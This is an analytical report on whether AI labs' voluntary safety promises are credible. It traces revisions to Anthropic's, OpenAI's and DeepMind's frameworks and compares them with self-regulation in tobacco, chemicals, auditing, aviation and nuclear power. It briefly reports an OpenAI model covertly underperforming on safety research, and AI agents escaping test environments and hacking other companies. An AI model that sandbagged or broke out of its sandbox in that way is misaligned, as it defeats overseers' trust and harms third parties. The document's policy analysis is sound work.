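Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best documented case of a promise that changed. The first version, from September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central clause, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

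A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls, which it still lists on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The second lapse was more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that it should track compliance better and make the policy more flexible, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

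In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed another requirement. Its third safety level had required protecting model weights against many kinds of thief, including all insiders except the most skilled of those working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. This may well be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month that it put the third level into effect and had to meet it.

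Anthropic kept its pause commitment through these changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the strictest safeguards are among the recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

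Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favored growth over regulation.
- Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. The company cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

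Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one careful developer pauses while its competitors carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This argument is serious and doesn't depend on greed, but it was already available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment before a rival's recklessness had forced it to choose.

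Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every competitor near that level has risks under control. Neither condition covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that worries most people. In other situations, the policy commits the company only to "strongly consider pausing".

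### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it always reserved the right to revise the policy. An employee made this case in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adding that earlier versions had warned that key commitments might change if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people easily getting the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had said exactly this on more than a dozen occasions, and had invited the reader to hold the company to it.

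Both accounts can be true, in which case Anthropic followed the text of a policy it was free to rewrite, while its staff encouraged people to rely on a firmer commitment. Readers of the next policy would be sensible to rely on its text rather than on what staff say about it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by labs as worthless. Because these outsiders know the record well, their distrust owes more to the company's conduct than to its founders' wealth.

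The rewrite also strengthened some commitments. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. The company also publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of these goals, on finding ways around its own safeguards, about three months early.

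Later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In July 2026 the company began to require public notice of every redaction in a risk report. It also narrowed guaranteed access to the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information. It clarified the threshold for automated AI research, which Claude Opus 5 did not cross. A model would not cross that threshold merely because AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, if the overall pace was steady or slowing.

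Four months later the company announced that it had met that threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the company's prospectus, filed on November 10, which based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and not on current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two documents don't contradict each other, because the system card assessed only that model. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the more worrying finding, that the company considered the threshold met.

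On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), which cited an essay by Dario Amodei. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a delay in training. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei admitted "many mistakes" but wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

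The strength of this signal depends on how much the pause costs Anthropic. The company may not have lost many sales yet, because it had released Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier. It can also end the pause at any time.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI loosened its own promise ten months before Anthropic did. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version instead required sufficient safeguards and added an exception. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. It also removed mass persuasion from the catastrophic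 risks tracked under the framework, addressing it through its rules for users instead.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, provided for putting a model on hold if it reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. In 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Its argument, similar to Anthropic's, was that one company's safeguards do little for society if other developers have none. It also extended the framework to AI that manipulates people, to models that resist human control, and to models used only inside the company. The Future of Life Institute counted this wider coverage as progress but urged the company to reverse its retreat on pausing.

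All three companies thus ended up promising less about what they would do alone. They added their exceptions to their promises to stop. A lab could lose the market by keeping such a promise, whereas it can keep a promise to test and report without losing much.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. For its July 2026 grades, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

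eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, while xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. The highest grade for "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole, was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both got.

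The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached a danger limit. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". They also judged that public reassurances from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial behavior or their lobbying on new laws. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

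The index is an imperfect measure of whether companies keep their promises. A company can lose marks for a policy the expert reviewers dislike, even if it has followed that policy perfectly. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from seven similar opinions or a sharp disagreement. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, according to a December 2025 newspaper article on Magzter, and its fall to a C could partly reflect how the reviewers weighed the evidence. eWeek cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

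The graders have interests of their own. The institute organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and its website promotes several campaigns on AI. Two of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur and David Krueger, founded their own groups, and Revanur's group lobbies for regulation. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's claims because of its interests should also discount the graders' findings somewhat. The finding about pause pledges needs the least discounting, because anyone can check it by comparing the old frameworks with the new ones.

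### Unfavorable findings the labs published themselves

The labs have also published evidence against themselves. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without revealing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

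These disclosures are hard to reconcile with the view that labs report only what helps them sell. The disclosure about safety research is the stronger evidence, because outsiders could hardly have discovered the problem without OpenAI's help. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems has less choice about disclosing it, because the victim may go public first. Neither kind of disclosure shows how many bad results a lab has withheld. They are a reason to lower q, the chance in the earlier example that a lab would call an unsafe model safe, but not to near zero.

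### Ownership, size and early signing

If owners' interests drove the companies' conduct, companies with different owners should have different records. The table lists who controls each company in late 2026, its score on the White House commitments, and its rank among the nine companies in the index.

| Company | Who has most control | White House score (end of 2024) | Index rank (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
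| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | 83% | 2nd |
| Anthropic | Its founders, with a trust that elects most directors | 80% | 1st |
| Google | Two founders | 77% | 3rd |
| Microsoft | Dispersed shareholders | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Dispersed shareholders | 67% | Not graded |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 67% | 4th |
| Apple | Dispersed shareholders | 13% | Not graded |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Did not sign | 7th |

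The two companies with a nonprofit or a trust in their structure lead both lists, which is some evidence that such arrangements help. But Google, which its founders control, also has a fairly good record, trailing Anthropic by only one question out of 30 on the White House commitments. xAI is also founder-controlled, but its record is bad, and the index's reviewers saw no sign of a meaningful safety team there. Records are no more consistent among companies with dispersed ownership, such as Microsoft and Apple.

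Company size also explains little of the difference in scores. Apple, one of the most valuable companies in the world, scored lowest, while Anthropic, far smaller at the time, came second. However, Apple had only five months between signing the commitments and being scored, and fewer of them suited its business.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Inflection was the exception among the July signatories, scoring only 37 percent after Microsoft had hired away most of its staff. The other six took the top six places, with an average of 74 percent. They are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, so the data can't separate the effect of signing early from that of membership. The association publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, which may have helped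 its members. It is at least as likely that companies building the most powerful models already had safety staff and published more about their work, and would have scored well whenever they signed.

Despite these differences, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all weakened their promises to pause. The companies themselves prefer to blame competition, which fits this pattern better than any one kind of ownership does. But competition doesn't clear the owners of responsibility, because a lab that refuses to pause because its rivals won't is also protecting its investors' money. Every leading lab has investors, so there is none without them to compare against.

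The public's opinions follow this record only loosely. In the Blue Rose Research survey, xAI was unpopular and also did badly in the index, but most people liked Google, and few knew enough about Anthropic, the top-ranked company in the index, to have a view. Most people who distrust the labs have never seen the documents containing these commitments, so they can't be reacting to specific clauses. Their suspicion is fairly accurate about promises to pause, but less fair to the leading labs' promises to test their models and report the results, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could document that they had done most of what they promised there.

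## How self-regulation lost or kept credibility in other industries

The AI labs made their first joint commitments in 2023, so it is too early to know how long such promises last or what replaces them. Cigarette makers, chemical companies, accountants, aircraft manufacturers and nuclear utilities vouched for their own conduct for much longer. All five industries lost public trust at some point, and the record is fairly clear on whether the cause was the owners' wealth or something the companies had done.

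### The cigarette companies' Frank Statement

In December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for their industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

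The Tobacco Industry Research Committee introduced itself on January 4, 1954, with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". *TIRC Announced*, a document from later litigation, reproduces the text. The sponsors, 14 companies and trade groups, wrote that they believed their products "are not injurious to health" and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to pay for research into smoking and health, under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and a board of advisers with no interest in the cigarette business. George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said in a speech that year that if the company had any thought that it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow".

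Nobody outside the industry checked whether the companies kept these promises. The companies picked the advisers, and none of the original advisers was known to believe that cigarettes caused disease. Their chairman testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey of scientists the committee had funded, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

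Meanwhile, the companies' own chemists had reached a different view. Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman wrote in 1962 that the company had not published much of its data on cigarette smoke because the data concerned cancer-causing compounds or material it might patent.

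Outsiders could prove this only decades later, when whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed internal documents. The first research based on them appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a paper on the lessons of tobacco for other industries. A 1989 planning document showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements on labels and marketing in Britain didn't work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to prevent binding rules and improve their standing with governments.

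Many people had stopped believing the reassurances well before that. In January 1954 Gallup found that 41 percent of Americans thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and in September 1999 it found that 92 percent did. In 1977 the psychologist Martin Fishbein told the Federal Trade Commission that almost half of smokers had not fully accepted that smoking was dangerous, which suggests that about half had. Doctors and government scientists had persuaded these people of the danger without any proof that the companies were lying. Even in 2001, nearly 60 percent of smokers agreed that cigarette companies still did not believe smoking could cause cancer, which, taken literally, means many smokers thought the companies were sincere.

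A 1998 legal settlement required the tobacco companies to dissolve three research bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, barred the companies from recreating those bodies in another form. Kessler ruled that the major companies had formed an illegal "enterprise" that was likely to continue. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, and 176 parties had ratified it by July 2012, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts*.

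Like the cigarette companies, AI labs pay for much of the research on their own products' dangers and choose many of the outsiders who examine those products. The labs' promises to pause also sound much like Weissman's promise to stop business. But the labs weakened their promises in public documents that anyone can compare, and OpenAI published its finding that one of its models had covertly done poor safety work, while R.J. Reynolds kept comparable findings to itself. Outsiders can also test a released model within days, whereas lung cancer takes decades to develop. That doesn't help with models a lab uses only internally, and outsiders have seen too few of the labs' internal records to know what else they contain.

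### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies started a program called Responsible Care in 1989 because their reputation was getting much worse. Favorable opinions of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The worst of several accidents during that decade was the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Polls also found that the public thought the industry did not put safety and the environment first. The polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careless company damaged the reputations of careful ones.

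In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox described and tested the Chemical Manufacturers Association's self-regulation program. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in the codes. The codes required certain activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. One code called for continuing reductions in waste but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Every year each company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

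King and Lenox compared members' pollution with that of non-members. Federal rules have required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not the owner belongs to an association. These reports gave them data on 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate for a typical plant of the same size, in the same branch of the industry, that year.

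Firms were more likely to belong to the program if they were dirtier than similar firms or operated in a dirtier branch of the industry. Members then failed to catch up. After the program began, non-members' yearly rate of reducing emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The researchers suggested that the program may have made critics look harder at companies outside it.

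The evidence that the program didn't help its members is stronger than the evidence that it held them back. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the members' slower progress relative to the rest of the industry was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002).

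King and Lenox attributed the result to opportunism. If outsiders can't tell which members do the work, a poor performer can join and get the same credit as a good one. They also pointed out that the association was protecting a shared reputation, which it could do by changing what people thought of chemical plants without changing the plants. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch don't have that option, because they will run out of fish if they don't actually catch less.

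The industry replied in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. This is reasonable evidence that outside criticism changed the program's rules, but much weaker evidence that members then polluted less, because a company can pass an inspection of its management system and still emit as much as before.

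The labs' safety frameworks have the same structure as the chemical codes, since each company sets its own limits and largely judges whether it has met them. Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the chemical program, but the White House commitments show no such pattern. The companies that signed first scored better than those that signed later, and xAI, which has one of the worst records, never signed. Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. They detected the members' poor performance because the law made every plant report the same kind of number, while Wang and colleagues had to score the labs on whatever the labs chose to publish.

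### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Investors rely on auditors to tell them whether a company's accounts are honest. Until 2002, American auditors wrote their own standards through the profession's main institute, and accounting firms reviewed each other's work. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, this arrangement survived a long series of failures, starting with the 1965 collapse of Westec, a Houston oil and mining company.

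Enron, then the seventh-largest company on the US stock market, went bankrupt in 2001 during a fraud investigation. Its executives had falsified the accounts, and congressional committees found that the practices of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had made this easier. Andersen admitted to shredding Enron documents. CFO Brew's *In 2002 SOX changed financial reporting forever* (2025) describes how a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice and it had to stop auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

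Brundage and colleagues use Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron as a warning for AI auditors. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so more than half of the fees came from consulting, which a stricter auditor might have lost. Andersen sometimes audited arrangements it had helped design, and it rewarded staff for keeping clients happy.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting an auditor could sell to a client and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The act also took away the power of the profession's institute to set standards for public company audits, which it had held since the 1930s, according to Pallais's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. The PCAOB (2012) described investors' trust before the reform as "crumbling". Senator Paul Sarbanes thought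 moving from peer review to an independent body had significantly improved auditing, and said the profession generally agreed. Sarbanes and the PCAOB both had reason to think well of the reform.

The act left one large conflict of interest in place, because companies still choose and pay their auditors, as factories did before the Gujarat audit experiment. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about careless work and box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

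Of the five cases, auditing bears most directly on whether an obvious financial interest destroys credibility. Everyone knew that companies paid their auditors, and senior partners at the big firms had been rich for decades. Investors relied on the audits anyway until a large fraud came out. Reformers then treated the payments as a cause of the failure and restricted some of them, but companies still paid their own auditors.

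AI evaluators depend on a handful of clients even more than Andersen did. They also have fewer agreed standards than accountants, who at least share rules for what counts as revenue. Andersen lost everything when people stopped believing it. The risk of such a collapse ought to keep auditors honest, but it did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

### Boeing's delegated certification

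Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that the design meets federal safety rules. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. Those employees answer to the FAA for their findings, but the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions.

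The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after six minutes, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). On both flights, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, and most pilots learned of it only after the first crash.

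After an 18-month investigation into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators for the House transportation committee blamed both Boeing and its regulator, the FAA. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) lists faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reported that the investigators also found deception by the company. They accused FAA managers of overruling the agency's own experts and siding with Boeing on design, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report,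 and the majority wanted to change how the FAA certifies aircraft, but both parties later voted for a reform.

Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had come to certify 96 percent of the plane's parts itself. They also cite internal surveys in which 39 percent of the employees who represented the FAA felt undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. A regulator that relies on employees under such pressure may usually receive honest reports but miss the few important ones.

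Trust in the FAA fell along with trust in Boeing. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did, although foreign regulators had usually followed the FAA's lead on American planes. A 2020 law limited how far manufacturers can certify safety-critical systems themselves and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. The law still let the FAA delegate some certification work to manufacturers, probably because the agency could not do it all itself.

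The labs resemble Boeing in some ways, because they employ most of the people who understand their products and are racing competitors. Boeing rushed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus. Outside evaluators who work inside a lab may face some of the same pressure as Boeing's representatives, though the lab doesn't decide on their promotions. A large difference is that the FAA has to approve an aircraft before anyone can sell it. But the FAA still failed with the MAX, even though it had the power to stop the plane and the right to see its design, so official approval alone may not be enough to make safety claims reliable.

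### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 surprised an industry that thought it had a good record. Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, said in the talk *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* that American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years without a major accident. But that record was only enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk was below about 0.75 percent per reactor each year. With 70 reactors running, that would still allow a major accident roughly every two years. The AI labs' record of causing no catastrophe so far supports even less confidence, because it covers only a few years of models that keep changing.

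By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they still fund. It sends teams of experienced plant operators to evaluate every American nuclear plant. It also trains staff, analyzes incidents and helps struggling plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on more than 100 interviews and found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and improved dramatically after it. He gave INPO much of the credit, and his book is the usual source for the view that self-regulation can work.

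The title refers to the industry's shared risk. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them and would also cost every operator money. Devanney explains in *Why is INPO far more effective* that reactor owners in effect insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability. Devanney, an opinion blogger who is scornful of the official regulator, adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

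Shared liability works only if the companies sharing it also inspect each other. Suppose five companies split the cost of any accident equally, and an accident costs $100 billion. A company that lowers its own chance of an accident by one percentage point saves $200 million on average. It would save $1 billion if it had to pay for its own accidents in full, so sharing the cost makes each company less careful about its own operations. But the other four companies together save $800 million when it becomes safer, which gives them a reason to send inspectors and to punish a member that ignores them.

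INPO also had the backing of a government regulator. King and Lenox noted that it had twice given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. They quoted Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They added that the nuclear industry had other advantages over the chemical industry, including fewer firms and regulation that limited economic competition between them.

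The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protesters who opposed new plants, rather than INPO, with whatever safety culture the industry had. The protesters learned enough engineering and law to challenge the experts, and the accident then led to more regulation and tougher enforcement. INPO was working during the same years, so it is hard to say how much it achieved by itself.

It is also unclear whether INPO won back the public's trust. Wallace counted 100 canceled plants and no new licenses in the 32 years after the accident, though high costs had already stopped most new orders. INPO keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential so that operators will speak frankly. Public Citizen's nuclear project sued to see INPO reports that the commission held, and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. INPO may have made the plants more trustworthy without giving outsiders a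 way to know it.

The labs share some of the nuclear industry's exposure to one another's accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, dozens of companies joined a safety alliance within weeks, presumably because they expected to suffer for it too. There are also few leading labs, which makes mutual inspection easier. But utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies and lost nothing by teaching each other, while a lab that helps a rival may lose customers to it. No law makes the labs pay for each other's accidents. An INPO for AI would therefore need the backing of a strong regulator even more than INPO did.

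### Whether wealth or deceit came first

The table compares self-regulation in tobacco, accounting and aviation before the loss of trust, in chemicals under Responsible Care, and in nuclear power under INPO. The last column gives what first turned people against each industry's assurances, though identifying this is partly a matter of judgment.

| Industry | Outside inspection | Penalties | Shared exposure to one firm's accident | What came first |
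|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | None | None | Not applicable, since every company's cigarettes did the harm | Medical evidence; proof of deceit came decades later |
| Chemicals | None of the codes, though the law required emissions reports | Expulsion, never used | High, through reputation | Accidents and pollution |
| Accounting | Reviews by other accounting firms | Weak until 2002 | Moderate | Proof of deceit |
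| Aviation | By the FAA, mostly through Boeing's employees | The FAA could refuse approval or ground planes | Low, since Airbus could gain | Two crashes, then evidence of deceit |
| Nuclear power | By INPO, with a federal regulator behind it | A report to the regulator, or loss of insurance | High, through reputation and liability | An accident |

In most of the five cases, something visible happened first, such as a crash or a rise in lung cancer, and people learned afterward what the companies had known. Resentment of the owners' wealth did not come first in any of them. Cigarette makers and accounting firms were very profitable while most people still believed them, so profit alone evidently didn't discredit what they said.

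The owners' financial interest still mattered. Once people had another reason to doubt the companies, the money explained why the companies had behaved as they did, and reformers tried to limit its influence. Congress limited auditors' consulting fees, and health officials stopped treating tobacco companies as partners. The polls on chemicals also suggest that suspicion of motives was part of the distrust, since people thought the industry put other things ahead of safety. But those polls can't show whether people would have been suspicious without Bhopal.

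One proven lie can make a company's later reassurances much less convincing to listeners who were unsure about its motives. The listener in the earlier example thought the lab was equally likely to call unsafe models safe 90 percent or 20 percent of the time. A reassurance raised that listener's belief that a model was safe from 0.5 to 0.65. If the lab is then found to have called one unsafe model safe, the listener should think there is an 82 percent chance that the lab's rate is 90 percent. The average expected rate therefore rises from 55 to 77 percent, and the next reassurance raises belief only from 0.5 to 0.56. News about the founders' fortunes would have to change the listener's estimate of that rate a great deal to have the same effect.

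Suspicion of the owners has come earlier in AI than in any of the five histories, so those histories can't show what such early suspicion leads to. Most Americans already expect the gains to go mainly to others and distrust the people who run the labs, although no AI system has caused a disaster like Bhopal and no court has exposed a deception like the cigarette companies'. The closest precedent is genetically modified food, where Europeans asked who would benefit before anyone had shown that the food was harmful. That precedent is discouraging for the labs, because a good safety record did not settle the question of who would benefit.

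### The bias toward studying failures

Five famous cases are a poor sample of self-regulation because historians and congressional investigators study arrangements that collapsed, and few people write about the ones that work. Suppose 20 of 100 self-regulating industries fail badly. If researchers write about 15 of the failures and 4 of the successes, failures will make up 79 percent of the cases in the literature but only 20 percent of the industries.

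People accept private judgments about profitable products every day. Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organization, puts its mark on about 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and most people who buy a lamp never think about who checked it. American film studios pay for age ratings, which King and Lenox mention as an example of an industry association relying on an independent board. Neither is much like a lab certifying its own model, since manufacturers and studios don't issue their own marks or ratings.

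Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that the codes appear in industries that citizens and governments already see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. Someone who compared industries with and without codes would therefore find more distrust where codes exist, and might wrongly conclude that the codes caused it. The same mistake is possible with AI companies, because the public was already worried about the technology when they made their promises to the White House.

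The bias can also make self-regulation look more successful than it was. The public learned what cigarette companies knew because lawsuits forced them to hand over their files. An industry that deceived people without facing such lawsuits would count today as a success. INPO's reputation also depends partly on luck. Lenox (2004) observed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. One more meltdown would probably have put INPO among the failures, even if its inspectors had done exactly the same work.

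## Whether public disbelief changes law and company conduct

Congress tightened the rules for auditors and aircraft makers only after disasters. Lawmakers have started to regulate AI labs' safety claims before a disaster on that scale has occurred. Public disbelief may have contributed, but experts and officials had their own worries, and the industry lobbied to shape the resulting rules.

### California's SB 53

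California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders were involved. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

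The law also requires companies to follow the framework, so a company that breaks a promise in it now breaks the law. But the company can rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official can reject the justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and published its reasons, so the law would not have prevented this.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. If a false reassurance let a lab launch early and earn an extra $50 million, the lab would still profit after paying that fine. Anthropic and SpaceX also now have public shareholders, who could sue over misleading statements. SB 53 also bars labs from punishing safety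 staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and this protection may matter more than the fine.

Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the definition did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those causing actual harm, added the good-faith exception, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In this case, people who suspect that the companies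 influence their own regulation are partly right.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, objected to its fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment largely followed California's model, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

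Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring an independent audit, which no other American jurisdiction does (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). The table draws on KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) for the three states.

| Law | In force | Outside check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation |
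| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Yearly audit of whether a company follows its framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

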